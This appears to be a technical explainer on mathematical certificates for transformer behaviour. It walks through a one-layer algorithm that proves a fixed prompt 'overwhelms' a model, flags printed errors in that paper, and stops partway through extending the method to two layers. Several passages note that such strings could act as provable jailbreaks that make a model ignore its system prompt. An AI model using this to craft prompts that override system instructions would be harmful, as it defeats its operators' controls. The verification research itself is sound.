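# Provable guarantees for transformers with more than one attention layer

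## What would a proof about a transformer's behaviour say?

A provable guarantee for a transformer is a mathematical proof that a particular trained model behaves in a stated way on every input in a stated set. Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current language models. They take in a text and compute, for every word or word fragment in their vocabulary, a score for how well it would continue the text. Even in a large network, this computation is an explicit formula with known numbers, so we can in principle prove theorems about it. In practice, a computer program does most of the proving. It reads the trained numbers (the weights) and computes a bound on some quantity, and a general theorem about the program ensures that the quantity cannot exceed the bound for any input in the set. The bound together with that proof is called a *certificate*.

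Useful certificates exist for models with a single layer of attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different places in a text. With several layers, the computed bounds tend to grow until they rule out very little. It is unclear whether the methods are inadequate or the problem itself is hard, and each would need a different solution.

### From text to logits

Language models such as GPT-2 are *decoders*, which predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. *Encoders* such as BERT read a text in both directions, and people often use them to classify it. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives pseudocode for a complete decoder, including its training and sampling procedures, in fewer than 50 lines.

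A tokenizer first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are common words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for each token, its *embedding*, and adds a second vector that depends on the token's position. (Some models instead encode position in the attention layers, by rotating the vectors that those layers compare.) The sum is the starting value of the *residual stream* at that position, a vector to which every later layer adds its output. In GPT-2 small, this vector has 768 coordinates and passes through 12 blocks of the same design.

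Each block makes two additions. The first comes from a set of attention heads, 12 per block in GPT-2 small. The second comes from a *feed-forward network*, two matrix multiplications with a simple non-linear function between them, which works on each position separately. With $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$ and $y_j^{(h)}$ for the output of head $h$ there,

$$x'_j = x_j + \sum_h y_j^{(h)}, \qquad x''_j = x'_j + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(x'_j)).$$

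LN stands for *layer normalization*, which keeps a vector's coordinates in a manageable range. It subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each coordinate.

Only the attention heads move information between positions. A head takes the normalized vector $z_j = \mathrm{LN}(x_j)$ and multiplies it by three learned matrices, which gives a *query* $q_j$, a *key* $k_j$ and a *value* $v_j$. The inner product of the query at one position with the key at another, divided by a constant, is the *attention score* of that pair. The *softmax* function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. Leaving out the constant bias terms, and with small changes to the notation of Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, one head at position $i$ computes

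$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad y_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of coordinates in a query (64 in GPT-2 small), and the matrix $W_O$ maps the average back to the width of the residual stream. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 at three positions give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The restriction to $j \le i$ is called the *causal mask*. Each position uses only itself and earlier positions, so adding text at the end never changes the vectors at earlier positions.

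After the last block, the model normalizes once more and multiplies the vector at the final position by an *unembedding* matrix. This gives one number, called a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. At temperature zero the model picks the token with the highest logit. At higher temperatures it samples a token using probabilities that a softmax computes from the logits. Because the prediction comes from the final position, the last token of the input has a special influence on it. In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (2025), Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron call this last token the query token and hold it constant in their proofs.

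Most of a transformer's computation is matrix multiplication and addition, which are easy to bound. The nonlinear steps are harder. An attention head multiplies queries by keys, exponentiates the results, and multiplies the resulting weights by values, where the queries, keys and values all depend on the input. Layer normalization divides by a quantity that varies with the input, and the feed-forward network applies its own nonlinear function. A bound on the logits has to account for all of these steps in every block.

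### A set of inputs and a property

Write $f$ for the trained model, $S$ for a set of inputs and $P$ for a property of the output. The typical guarantee then reads

$$\text{for every } x \in S, \quad P(f(x)) \text{ holds.}$$

The model is given, so only $S$ and $P$ remain to be chosen. These choices determine how useful the theorem is, and they may differ greatly between two papers that both report "verified transformers".

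The most ambitious choice of $S$ in this literature contains all strings up to some length. Stambler and colleagues keep a *fixed string* at the start and the query token at the end, and let the *free tokens* between them be anything. If the next token is the same for every choice of free tokens up to the stated length, the fixed string has *overwhelmed* the model. They give an algorithm that can prove this for a one-layer transformer. Such a string could make a model ignore part of its system prompt, which would be a provable jailbreak. The proof would also show that the model cannot do certain tasks, such as computing the parity of the free tokens, because its answer doesn't depend on them.

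A smaller set contains only the reorderings of one string. Stambler and colleagues illustrate its use with two code snippets that differ only in whether the line `a = 1` comes before or after `b = a + 1`. A model that provably gives the same output for all orderings cannot distinguish the program that runs from the one that crashes. Twenty-five different tokens have about $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ orderings, far fewer than the number of arbitrary strings of that length.

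Listed substitutions give a smaller set of inputs still. Each word has a list of allowed replacements, such as its synonyms, and the number of inputs is the product of the lengths of the lists. Ten words with five candidates each give just under ten million sentences, few enough to run them all through a small model. Twenty such words give about $10^{14}$, which is too many to run.

Much of the work on verifying transformers uses small balls around embeddings instead of these sets. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, let the vector of a chosen word move by at most a distance $\epsilon$ in any direction, and look for the largest $\epsilon$ at which they can still prove that a classifier keeps its answer. Balls are mathematically convenient, but their meaning for text is less clear, because almost none of the vectors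 in them are the embedding of any token. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) usually sets the radius at 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the ball contains only one real text, the original. A certificate for such a ball proves that the model is stable under tiny numerical disturbances, but it covers no other sentence. Liu and colleagues hope that balls large enough to contain a word's synonyms will rule out attacks by synonym. That seems right, but it requires a proof that holds at that radius.

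On the side of the output, the simplest property is that the top token stays the same. Proofs usually go through a number that implies it, the *logit margin*. If $k$ is the token that the model picks on some reference input, the margin at $x$ is the logit of $k$ minus the highest logit among the other tokens:

$$m(x) = f(x)_k - \max_{j \ne k} f(x)_j .$$

The margin is positive on all of $S$ exactly when $k$ has a strictly higher logit than every other token on each input in $S$. Because the margin is a number, a program can bound it. Stambler and colleagues call the difference between the highest and second-highest logits on a single input the *peak-to-peak difference*. Neither quantity determines how the model behaves when it samples at a higher temperature, because the probabilities can change a good deal while the top token stays the same.

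A theorem about accuracy over a distribution fits the form less neatly. It puts a lower bound on the share of inputs from that distribution that the model gets right, so the model may still fail on individual inputs. Stambler and colleagues cite as an example a 2024 proof by Jason Gross and colleagues that a small trained transformer picks out the largest token of a sequence with at least a certain probability. Such a guarantee is weaker than one about every input, but it may be the only true one available for a model that makes mistakes.

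### Sound, complete, vacuous

A method is *sound* if its certificates are never wrong. A sound method may still fail to produce a certificate, or produce one too loose to help. The *gap* is the distance between the certified bound and the true worst case, and it measures how loose the certificate is.

Suppose someone wants to prove that no rival token ever overtakes token $k$. They need an upper bound on the best rival's lead over $k$, which is the margin with its sign reversed, and the proof succeeds if that bound is below zero. Suppose the largest lead over the set is actually −1, so the property holds. Layer normalization at the end of the model limits the size of every logit, whatever the input. Say the limit is 10 in either direction, so no lead can exceed 20. Three sound methods might then return these bounds.

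| Certified bound on the rival's lead | Gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.6 | the property is proved |
| 3 | 4 | inconclusive |
| 50 | 51 | vacuous |

All three bounds are correct. The bound of 3 excludes leads between 3 and 20 but leaves the question open. Liu and colleagues call it a false alarm when a tool reports a possible violation because of such a bound but there is no violation. The bound of 50 is *vacuous* because it excludes only leads that the size of the logits had already ruled out.

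A *complete* method finds a proof whenever the property holds. The algorithm of Stambler and colleagues returns either "Overwhelmed" or "Inconclusive", so it is sound but not complete. For networks built from piecewise-linear units, Ataei lists several complete approaches, including mixed-integer programming and branch-and-bound, a search that keeps splitting the input set into smaller cases. Their running time often grows exponentially with the size of the network, so nearly everyone who works on transformers settles for sound but incomplete methods.

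The table shows the gap only because the example stipulated the true worst case, which nobody knows for a real model. A researcher who gets the bound of 3 cannot tell from it whether the method is weak or the model is fragile, and the same is true of any loose bound for a deep model. Ataei makes this complaint about the existing verifiers for attention, which are sound but don't guarantee how close their bounds are to the true worst case.

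### Why not just test?

There are $30{,}000^{25}$, or roughly $10^{112}$, strings of 25 free tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000, which is about the size of the vocabulary in the BERT tokenizer that Stambler and colleagues use. A machine that had run a billion inputs per second since the Big Bang would have covered about one string in $10^{85}$. A ball around an embedding contains infinitely many inputs.

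Random sampling works better than this if the question is how often the model fails. If a million random strings all pass, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million strings fail. *Statistical guarantees* build on this kind of reasoning. For example, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives formal bounds on the probability of harmful outputs. But with $10^{112}$ possible strings, more than $10^{106}$ could still fail, and someone trying to break the model won't choose strings at random.

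Directed search is stronger than random sampling because it follows the model's gradients towards bad inputs. If it finds one, the property is false and no sound method could have proved it. If it finds nothing, the property may hold or the search may have been poor. Either way, the search gives a lower bound on the true worst case. A certificate gives an upper bound, so the difference between the two limits how far the certificate can be from the true worst case.

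### Why depth matters

Most proofs about complete trained models have concerned one-layer models or small classifiers. Stambler and colleagues experiment on a one-layer transformer and report that extending their method directly to deeper models gives bounds too loose to be useful. Liu and colleagues verify sentiment classifiers with one, two, three and six layers and a four-layer TinyBERT, but allow only one word's embedding to change at a time. Zhang and colleagues study the largest model, GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Within very small balls, they certify the top next token against the whole vocabulary for 20 of 50 inputs. They describe all their results as sound, but beyond the first layer the certificates depend on an error term that they estimated by sampling and then doubled for safety, so these certificates are not fully proved. Attacks on 450 combinations of input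 and radius found no counterexample. Their method also has a fully proved version of the error term, but on a synthetic four-layer model it is at least 75 times as large as the sampled one. GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and has 12 blocks, while the large models now in use have dozens.

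## How does the one-layer algorithm prove that a prompt overwhelms a model?

In a one-layer model, the free tokens affect the prediction mainly through the weighted averages that the attention heads compute. The query token's own vector reaches the output through the residual stream and the feed-forward network, neither of which brings in information from other positions. If the fixed string receives nearly all the weight in those averages, the free tokens can move the logits only slightly, and they cannot change the next token if the top logit leads by enough. Stambler and colleagues (February 2025, revised May 2025) turned this idea into an algorithm that computes how far the logits can move.

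Their model is

$$M = \mathrm{Unembed} \circ (\mathrm{Attn} + \mathrm{FFN} + I) \circ \mathrm{LN} \circ E .$$

The model first applies the embedding $E$ and layer normalization. The attention heads, the feed-forward network and the identity $I$ all take the same normalized vectors as input, and the unembedding matrix turns the sum of their outputs into logits. Attention and the feed-forward network run in parallel, as in the open-source GPT-NeoX, whereas in GPT-2 the feed-forward network's input includes attention's output. The model has no causal mask, but this hardly matters with one layer because the last position attends to the whole text anyway.

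### Half the lead

To prove that a fixed string overwhelms the model for up to $n_{\text{free}}$ free tokens, the algorithm compares two numbers. One is the *worst-case deviation* of a function $f$ on a set of inputs $S$,

$$W(f; S) = \sup_{x,\,x' \in S} \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert_\infty ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ is the size of the largest coordinate. For the whole model, $W$ is the most that any single logit can change between two inputs in the set. The other number is the peak-to-peak difference $\mathrm{PTP}(x)$, the top logit's lead on one input $x$.

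The theorem is that if $W(M;S) < \mathrm{PTP}(x)/2$ for some $x$ in $S$, then the top token is the same on all of $S$. To see why, let $k$ be the top token at $x$ and $j$ any other token. On another input $x'$, the logit of $k$ has fallen by at most $W$ and the logit of $j$ has risen by at most $W$, so

$$M(x')_k - M(x')_j \;\ge\; M(x)_k - M(x)_j - 2W \;\ge\; \mathrm{PTP}(x) - 2W \;>\; 0 .$$

Suppose the two largest logits are 12 and 7. If each logit deviates by at most 2, the largest stays at or above 10 and all the others stay at or below 9. With a deviation of 3, the two ranges overlap and the theorem is inconclusive.

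Computing the peak-to-peak difference takes one run of the model, and any input in the set will do, so a user can try several and keep the largest difference. The difficult part is $W$, which ranges over every pair of inputs. Stambler and colleagues bound it from above piece by piece rather than computing it exactly. They use the facts that the deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the deviations, and that passing a vector through a function multiplies the deviation by at most that function's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch a distance.

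### Normalization, and an unusual definition of it

The first step of their general algorithm, Algorithm 1, bounds what layer normalization can do. Write $e_{ij}$ for coordinate $j$ of the embedding at position $i$. The normalized coordinate is $z_{ij} = e_{ij} B_j + S_j$, with a scale and a shift

$$B_j = \frac{\gamma_j}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_j + \varepsilon}}, \qquad S_j = \beta_j - \mu_j B_j .$$

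Here $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ are learned constants, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. In the paper, $\mu_j$ and $\mathrm{Var}_j$ are the mean and variance of coordinate $j$ *across all positions* in the text, so they depend on the free tokens. Changing the word at one position therefore changes the normalized vector at every position.

The algorithm finds intervals for the scale $B_j$ and shift $S_j$ by letting every free position hold the most extreme token in the vocabulary. For example, if there are 400 fixed and query tokens in total, their embeddings average zero in some coordinate, and no embedding exceeds 1 in absolute value there, then 25 free tokens can move the mean by at most 25/425, or about 0.06, in either direction. A similar calculation bounds the variance, and the two bounds together give the intervals for $B_j$ and $S_j$. (The printed interval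 for the shift omits the minus sign and the constant $\beta_j$. The correct one runs over $\beta_j - \mu_j B_j$.) The proof then lets the scale and shift take any values in their intervals, even values that the text being considered could not produce. Because this *lifting* only adds cases, the bound remains valid, though it may be looser.

Standard layer normalization, as in GPT-2, takes the mean and variance over the coordinates of a single token's vector. The paper instead normalizes across positions, and its appendix repeats that definition, so this isn't an isolated slip. With standard normalization, most of the trouble would disappear for a one-layer model that, like this one, encodes position by rotating queries and keys. Each token would have the same normalized vector in every text, so a program could compute these vectors once for the whole vocabulary. The scale and shift would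 need no intervals, and free tokens could influence the prediction only through attention.

The general algorithm handles a coupling between positions that ordinary models lack, so a version for ordinary models would be simpler and give tighter bounds. The paper's certificates apply to the trained model only if that model normalizes across positions as described. If it used the standard operation, the formulas bound a different network and the certificates would need to be recomputed.

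### How much attention can the free tokens take?

The algorithm next bounds the attention score between the query token and each position. For a position in the fixed string, the token is known, and only the scale and shift vary. For a free position, the algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary and keeps the lowest and highest possible scores. Each score is a sum of terms $x_i A_{ij} y_j$, where $x$ and $y$ are the two normalized vectors and the matrix $A$ combines the query matrix, the key matrix and the rotation for the distance between the positions. The algorithm bounds each term separately by checking the four combinations of extreme values of $x_i$ and $y_j$, then adds the bounds.

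Anyone implementing this should check two of the printed routines. The one for the minimum of such a sum computes the maximum. The one for the scores divides by the square root of the full embedding width, but the paper defines an attention head using the square root of the width per head. In a model with several heads, the routine's divisor is too large, which makes the scores look closer together than they are.

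The softmax then turns scores into shares of attention. Let $F$ be the sum of $e^{s}$ over the free positions and $C$ the same sum over the fixed string and the query token. The free tokens' share is $F/(C+F)$. It grows with $F$ and shrinks with $C$, so its largest possible value is

$$\phi_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{C_{\min} + F_{\max}},$$

and swapping minimum and maximum gives the smallest value $\phi_{\min}$. Stambler and colleagues regard these extremes as the most consequential quantities in the bound on attention.

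Suppose a prompt has 400 fixed tokens, including the query token, each with score 0, and 25 free tokens, each with a score of at most 1. Then $C = 400$ and $F_{\max} = 25e \approx 68$, so the free tokens can receive at most $68/468$, or 14.5%, of the attention. With 4,000 fixed tokens, the limit is 1.7%.

A longer fixed string therefore dilutes the free tokens only in proportion to its length, whereas the weight of the free tokens grows exponentially with their scores. If the free tokens could score 5 instead of 1, the limit with 400 fixed tokens would rise to 90%, and it would take almost 22,000 fixed tokens to bring it back to 14.5%. If the interval for the scores is a few units too wide, the proof can fail even when the model does ignore the free tokens.

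### From shares to a change in the output

A small share of attention limits how much the head's output can move. Let $p_i$ be the attention weight and $v_i$ the value vector at position $i$ for one input, and $p'_i$ and $v'_i$ the same for another. The difference between the two outputs is

$$\sum_{\text{fixed}} (p_i - p'_i)\, v_i \;+\; \sum_{\text{fixed}} p'_i\,(v_i - v'_i) \;+\; \sum_{\text{free}} p_i v_i \;-\; \sum_{\text{free}} p'_i v'_i ,$$

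where "fixed" includes the query token. The first sum is the effect of moving weight onto or off the fixed tokens, and the second is the effect of normalization on their values. The last two sums contain everything the free tokens contribute directly. Bounding each part gives

$$W_{\text{attn}} \;\le\; D\,R_{\text{fix}} \;+\; (1-\phi_{\min})\,\lVert V\rVert\,\delta \;+\; 2\,\phi_{\max}\,R_{\text{free}} .$$

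$R_{\text{fix}}$ and $R_{\text{free}}$ are the largest coordinates a value vector can have at fixed and free positions, respectively. $D$ is the largest total change in the weights on the fixed tokens, $\sum |p_i - p'_i|$. $\delta$ is the farthest that normalization can move a fixed token's vector, and $\lVert V\rVert$ is the largest factor by which the value matrix can increase a vector's largest coordinate.

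The proof supports this bound once its steps are repaired, but the printed Lemma 4.12 differs in two terms. Its first term uses the normalized embeddings without multiplying them by the value matrix, so the printed bound can be too small when that matrix greatly enlarges vectors. Its normalization term has the factor $\phi_{\max}$, where the proof gives the share of the fixed tokens. With 400 fixed tokens in the example above, these two factors are 0.145 and close to 1.

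The proof also has a gap in its treatment of $D$. It replaces the sum of the absolute changes in the weights with the change in their sum, $\phi_{\max} - \phi_{\min}$. This is safe when the fixed tokens' scores are constant, because each weight is then a constant divided by $C+F$, and all the fixed weights rise or fall together. It isn't safe when normalization can change those scores. For example, the weights of two fixed tokens might go from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.3, which changes the weighted average of their values even though the total weight stays the same. Bounding each weight separately and adding up the widths of the intervals would fix the proof, but the resulting bound would be somewhat looser. With standard normalization no repair is needed, because the fixed scores are constant and $\delta$ is zero.

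Continuing the example under that assumption, suppose no value vector has a coordinate above 1 in absolute value. The free share is between 0 and 0.145, so the bound is $0.145 + 2 \times 0.145$, or about 0.44. The printed lemma has an extra factor of two in its first term and would give 0.58. Even 0.44 is larger than necessary, because the terms cannot all reach their maximum together. The fixed tokens lose as much weight as possible only if one of the two inputs gives its free tokens almost no attention, and those free tokens then contribute almost nothing. Bounding the terms jointly gives $2\phi_{\max}$, or 0.29, which is attainable with these numbers.

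For a model with several heads, the paper places their outputs side by side, so the largest coordinate of the combined output is the largest coordinate of any head's output. Most models also multiply the combined output by a matrix, called $W_O$ in the formula for GPT-2, and a certificate for such a model must include that matrix.

### The rest of the model

The feed-forward network and the residual stream depend only on the query token's normalized vector. The query token is constant, so this vector can change only if the normalization changes. If the vector moves by at most $\delta_q$, the residual stream moves by at most $\delta_q$ and the feed-forward output by at most $\mathrm{Lip}(\mathrm{FFN})\,\delta_q$. The paper's bound on $\delta_q$ takes a maximum over the entire vocabulary, but the query token is known, so the bound would be easy to tighten.

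Adding everything up and passing it through the unembedding gives

$$W \le \mathrm{Lip}(\mathrm{Unembed}) \cdot \big(W_{\text{attn}} + \mathrm{Lip}(\mathrm{FFN})\,\delta_q + \delta_q\big).$$

The algorithm then runs the model on one sampled input and returns "Overwhelmed" if $W$ is below half the peak-to-peak difference, and "Inconclusive" otherwise. In a model of width 512, each logit is a weighted sum of 512 coordinates. If those weights averaged 0.04 in absolute value, the unembedding could multiply the deviation by about 20. With a bound of 0.44 on the deviation, each logit could then change by up to 8.7, so the top token would have to lead by more than 17.4 for the algorithm to return "Overwhelmed". With 4,000 fixed tokens, a lead of just over 2 would be enough.

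Each run of the algorithm shows only that the top token is the same for all strings of one total length. The definition of overwhelming covers *all* free strings of up to $n_{\text{free}}$ tokens, so a proof needs a separate run for each length and a check that the top token is the same at every length.

Stambler and colleagues also suggest swapping the roles of prompt and problem. The fixed string would hold an instance of a problem, such as a list of bits whose parity the model should compute, and the free tokens would hold the instructions. If the instance overwhelms the model and the answer is wrong, no instructions with that number of tokens can make the model solve it. They also propose counting how often overwhelming strings occur at a given text length, as a rough measure of how much a model can do with a text that long.

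### What happens as the string grows?

Dilution improves with length, which suggests that a long enough string would overwhelm any one-layer model. An appendix to the paper proves a version of this for a model with no position encoding, where the fixed string is one token $r$ repeated many times and the query token is also $r$. If the free tokens become a vanishing fraction of the text as it grows, the worst-case deviation goes to zero. The paper presents its bounds as a worst-case form of *over-squashing*, in which single input tokens lose influence on the final representation.

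The peak-to-peak difference is easy to find in this case. If all the free tokens are also $r$, every value vector is the same, so their average is the same for any length of text. A single calculation therefore gives the lead at every length. If the lead is positive, the deviation eventually drops below half of it.

The proof relies on the vocabulary being finite, so no token's score can exceed the score of $r$ by more than some constant $\Delta$. The free tokens' share is then at most about $n_{\text{free}}\, e^{\Delta} / n_{\text{fix}}$, which goes to zero. The printed proof calls $\Delta$ small and later treats it as if it went to zero. Neither is true in general, but the argument works for any finite $\Delta$.

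The required prompt length depends heavily on $\Delta$. Holding 25 free tokens to 1% of the attention takes about 6,700 repetitions when $\Delta = 1$ and about 55 million when $\Delta = 10$.

The paper's form of normalization subtracts the mean across positions. When every position holds the same token, that mean equals the token's embedding, so the subtraction leaves only the learned offset $\beta$, and the theorem's limiting prediction is the same whichever token is repeated. With standard normalization, the theorem still holds by the same argument about shares, but the limiting prediction can depend on the repeated token $r$, as one would want.

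### Reordering instead of replacing

Algorithm 2 covers the smaller set of inputs in which only the order of the free tokens, say the words of one sentence, may change. The mean and variance across positions don't depend on order, so the scale and shift are constants. The query token's normalized vector is constant as well, and the deviations of the feed-forward network and the residual stream are exactly zero. In the bound on attention, $\delta$ disappears and the fixed tokens' scores are constant, which closes the gap in the proof. What is left is

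$$W \le \mathrm{Lip}(\mathrm{Unembed}) \cdot \big((\phi_{\max} - \phi_{\min})\,R_{\text{fix}} + 2\,\phi_{\max}\,R_{\text{free}}\big),$$

with $R_{\text{free}}$ now taken over the words of the sentence only.

Order still affects the scores through the position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. To find the largest and smallest possible $F$, Stambler and colleagues first give a naive method that picks the most extreme token for each position separately, so the same token can fill several positions. Suppose one token has $e^{s}$ of 5 at the first position and 4 at the second, and another has 1 at the first and 2 at the second. The naive method puts $F$ between 1 + 2 = 3 and 5 + 4 = 9, while the two real orderings give 5 + 2 = 7 and 1 + 4 = 5.

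A linear program removes this error. It has a variable $x_{j,t}$ for each position $j$ and token $t$, equal to 1 if the token goes there and 0 if not, and it solves

$$\min \sum_{j,t} e^{s_{j,t}}\, x_{j,t} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_t x_{j,t} = 1, \quad \sum_j x_{j,t} = 1, \quad x_{j,t} \ge 0,$$

and the same with a maximum. (The printed version sums over tokens inside the exponential, which cannot be right.) The constraints allow fractions, such as half a token in each of two positions, so the paper describes the result as a relaxation, an easier problem whose answer is guaranteed to bound the original one. In fact nothing is lost. By a classical theorem of Birkhoff, the corners of this set of fractional assignments are exactly the real orderings, and a linear program always has an optimal solution at a corner. For 25 tokens the program needs only 625 variables to find the exact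 extremes over all orderings.

The looseness enters afterwards, in the term $2\phi_{\max} R_{\text{free}}$. In a model with no position encoding, attention is a weighted average that ignores order, so reordering the free tokens changes nothing. The linear program would correctly give $\phi_{\min} = \phi_{\max}$, and the first term would vanish, but the second would be as large as before. Algorithm 2 proves that order doesn't matter only by proving that the free tokens barely matter in any order. If a model pays close attention to a sentence but ignores its word order, the algorithm can't prove that the order doesn't matter.

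Stambler and colleagues say their method takes $\tilde{O}(n_{\text{fix}}^2 + n_{\text{free}}^3)$ time and memory, where the notation hides logarithmic factors. They state this in the abstract and do not derive it. The cubic term probably comes from the linear program, since standard methods for assignment problems take cubic time. For 475 fixed and 25 free tokens, this is about 240,000, before factors for the size of the model, so computing time does not limit the method with one layer.

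### The experiment

The paper tests only the permutation version. It does not report running Algorithm 1 on a trained model, so it gives no example of a string that provably overwhelms a trained model for arbitrary free text.

The test model has one layer of width 512 and uses the BERT tokenizer. Stambler and colleagues trained it for 20 epochs to predict the next token on AG News, a collection of news texts. They used three kinds of fixed string, at lengths up to about 500 tokens in total: random characters (letters, digits and punctuation), sentences from the AG News test set, and the phrase "what is it" repeated. The free tokens, which could appear in any order, were those of either the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech or a sentence from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. The query token was a question mark.

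The bound on the deviation tends to fall as the fixed string gets longer, though it falls steadily only for the repeated phrase. In all six combinations of fixed and free text, the bound changes little up to about 180 tokens, then drops sharply there and again near 350. The algorithm proves overwhelming in some cases with the longer fixed strings. The linear program helped most with news sentences as the fixed string and Hemingway as the free one. The peak-to-peak differences in Stambler and colleagues' plots go up to about 30, so the bound has to be below 15, at the very least, to prove overwhelming.

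The paper calls the drops a "phase transition" and doesn't explain them. Dilution alone can't cause them, because with constant scores, going from 100 to 500 fixed tokens cuts the free tokens' share of attention by at most a factor of five, while the scale of the plot for the repeated phrase and Hamlet runs from 1,000 down to 0.01. The scores or the values must also be changing, which is possible in this model because a longer string changes the normalization at every position and puts fixed tokens at new distances from the query token. It is unclear which of these two effects produces the jumps at those two lengths, and a test on a model with standard normalization would help to separate them.

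It is also unclear how tight the bounds are, because the paper doesn't compare them with the deviations that a few thousand random orderings would produce. Without that comparison, the strings under 180 tokens remain undecided.

Algorithm 2 refers to the attention formula for permutations, printed as Lemma 5.4, which omits the value matrix from its first term, as the general formula does. That term also has a factor of two where the proof needs only one, so the printed formula remains valid if the value matrix at most doubles the largest coordinate, but may fail otherwise. The paper doesn't say whether the code included the matrix, so the certificates for the reported cases of overwhelming are best regarded as provisional until someone recomputes them.

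The last test checks whether overwhelming persists as the model keeps writing. A certificate for the first token doesn't directly cover the second. But if the first token is the same for every ordering of the free tokens, it can join the fixed string, and the algorithm can run again. If every run succeeds, the whole continuation is provably the same for every ordering. Stambler and colleagues started from certified strings with a total length of around 480 tokens and followed the model for about a dozen more. With Hamlet as the free text and the repeated or random string as the fixed one, the certificate held throughout. With Hemingway as the free text, or with news sentences as the fixed string, the bound rose above the threshold after a few tokens. The algorithm could then no longer prove that the continuations were the same, although they may still have been.

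## What changes when a second attention layer reads the first?

The one-layer proof uses a list of known vectors, one for each token that could occupy a free position. A second attention layer reads vectors in which the first layer has already mixed the tokens. Stambler and colleagues would extend their method by approximating Lipschitz constants, but they give no figures for the resulting loose bounds and don't say which step fails. The derivation below works this out from the definitions and, apart from results credited to named papers, is original and unpublished.

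This example uses a decoder with a causal mask, standard layer normalization, and queries and keys rotated to encode position. The input is 399 fixed tokens, then 25 free tokens, then the query token, which counts as the 400th fixed token, as in the earlier examples. The vocabulary has 30,000 tokens.

### From a list to a region

Each free position holds one of 30,000 known vectors when it enters the first layer, but the vector that leaves the layer also depends on the tokens before it. The first free position still has 30,000 possible vectors, because everything before it is constant. The second has 900 million, the third 27 trillion, and the last about $10^{112}$. For a small model, a program might be able to check every possible vector at the first two positions.

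For the others, the program has to enclose the reachable vectors in a simpler set. One box around all of them would be huge, since it would have to cover every token in the vocabulary. It is better to use a separate box for each token that could stand at the position. The residual stream there is the token's own embedding plus whatever the first block adds, so the program can bound the addition separately for each token. This gives 30,000 boxes per position, and they are small if the first layer puts little attention weight on the other free tokens. The looseness of the bound then depends on the size of the boxes, not on the astronomical number of reachable vectors.

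Computing the boxes takes more work than the one-layer proof did. That proof needed attention's output only at the query position, which required 750,000 scores per head between the query token and possible free tokens. With a second layer, the program also needs the output at the free positions, where the attending token is unknown too. It has to score every pair of vocabulary tokens at every distance up to 24, which is more than 20 billion scores per head but still feasible.

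Boxes also contain vectors that no text can produce. After layer normalization, but before the learned scale and offset, the squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to at most $d$, and no coordinate can exceed $\sqrt{d-1}$ in size. Zhang and colleagues use this limit to cap the width of their sets at every layer, however loose the earlier bounds are. The cap, about 27.7 in GPT-2 small, keeps the bound finite, but a box with every coordinate at the cap has corners about 28 times as far from the origin as any real normalized vector.

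For this reason Zhang and colleagues describe the set of possible vectors at each position with polynomials in shared parameters rather than plain boxes. The polynomials preserve some of the relations between coordinates. The description stays exact under matrix multiplication, and also under the product of queries and keys in models like BERT-tiny, where no normalization comes directly before that product. The method still has to enlarge the set at the softmax, the normalization and the feed-forward network's non-linear function.

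### A fixed string that comes first stays fixed

The 399 fixed tokens at the start need no enclosure, because the causal mask stops them from attending to later tokens. Their embeddings are constant. If their vectors are constant on entering a block, attention at those positions averages constants. Normalization and the feed-forward network work on one position at a time, so the vectors are still constant on leaving the block. By induction, at every layer the fixed tokens' keys and values are the same whatever the free tokens are, and a program can compute them all in one run of the model.

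Companies that serve language models already rely on this when they store a prompt's keys and values and reuse them for each new continuation. Pustovit (2026), in *Knowledge Packs*, proves the property by the same induction and tests it on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have about eight billion parameters each. On 700 questions, reusing the stored vectors gave exactly the same outputs as processing the full text. In practice, an exact match also depends on how the hardware runs the computation. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) makes the claim for deterministic kernels, which are low-level routines that give the same result each time.

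The property holds only for text at the very beginning. *Mirage* (2026), a paper on timing attacks against shared caches, explains that two requests can share stored vectors only as far as they agree from the first token on. If fixed text comes after the free tokens, its vectors can depend on them from the first layer onwards. This affects one of the uses that Stambler and colleagues propose. A jailbreak string meant to make a model ignore its system prompt would normally come after that prompt. The free text is then at the front, and the mask does not stop the jailbreak string's vectors from depending on it.

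With the fixed string first, only the free positions and the query, 26 of the 425 positions, have varying vectors at the second layer. The published one-layer model has no mask, so if it had a second layer of the same design, every fixed token would attend to the free tokens at layer one and all 425 vectors would vary at layer two. Adding a mask wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because the model's normalization averages over positions, which would make the fixed tokens' vectors depend on the free tokens.

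### The query moves too

At layer one the query token has a constant vector. After layer one, this vector includes the output of attention, which depends on the free tokens. Write $\bar q$ and $\bar k$ for a query and a key on some reference input, and $\Delta q$ and $\Delta k$ for their changes on another input. Up to the constant $\sqrt{d_k}$, the score at layer two is

$$(\bar q + \Delta q)\cdot(\bar k + \Delta k) = \bar q\cdot\bar k + \Delta q\cdot\bar k + \bar q\cdot\Delta k + \Delta q\cdot\Delta k .$$

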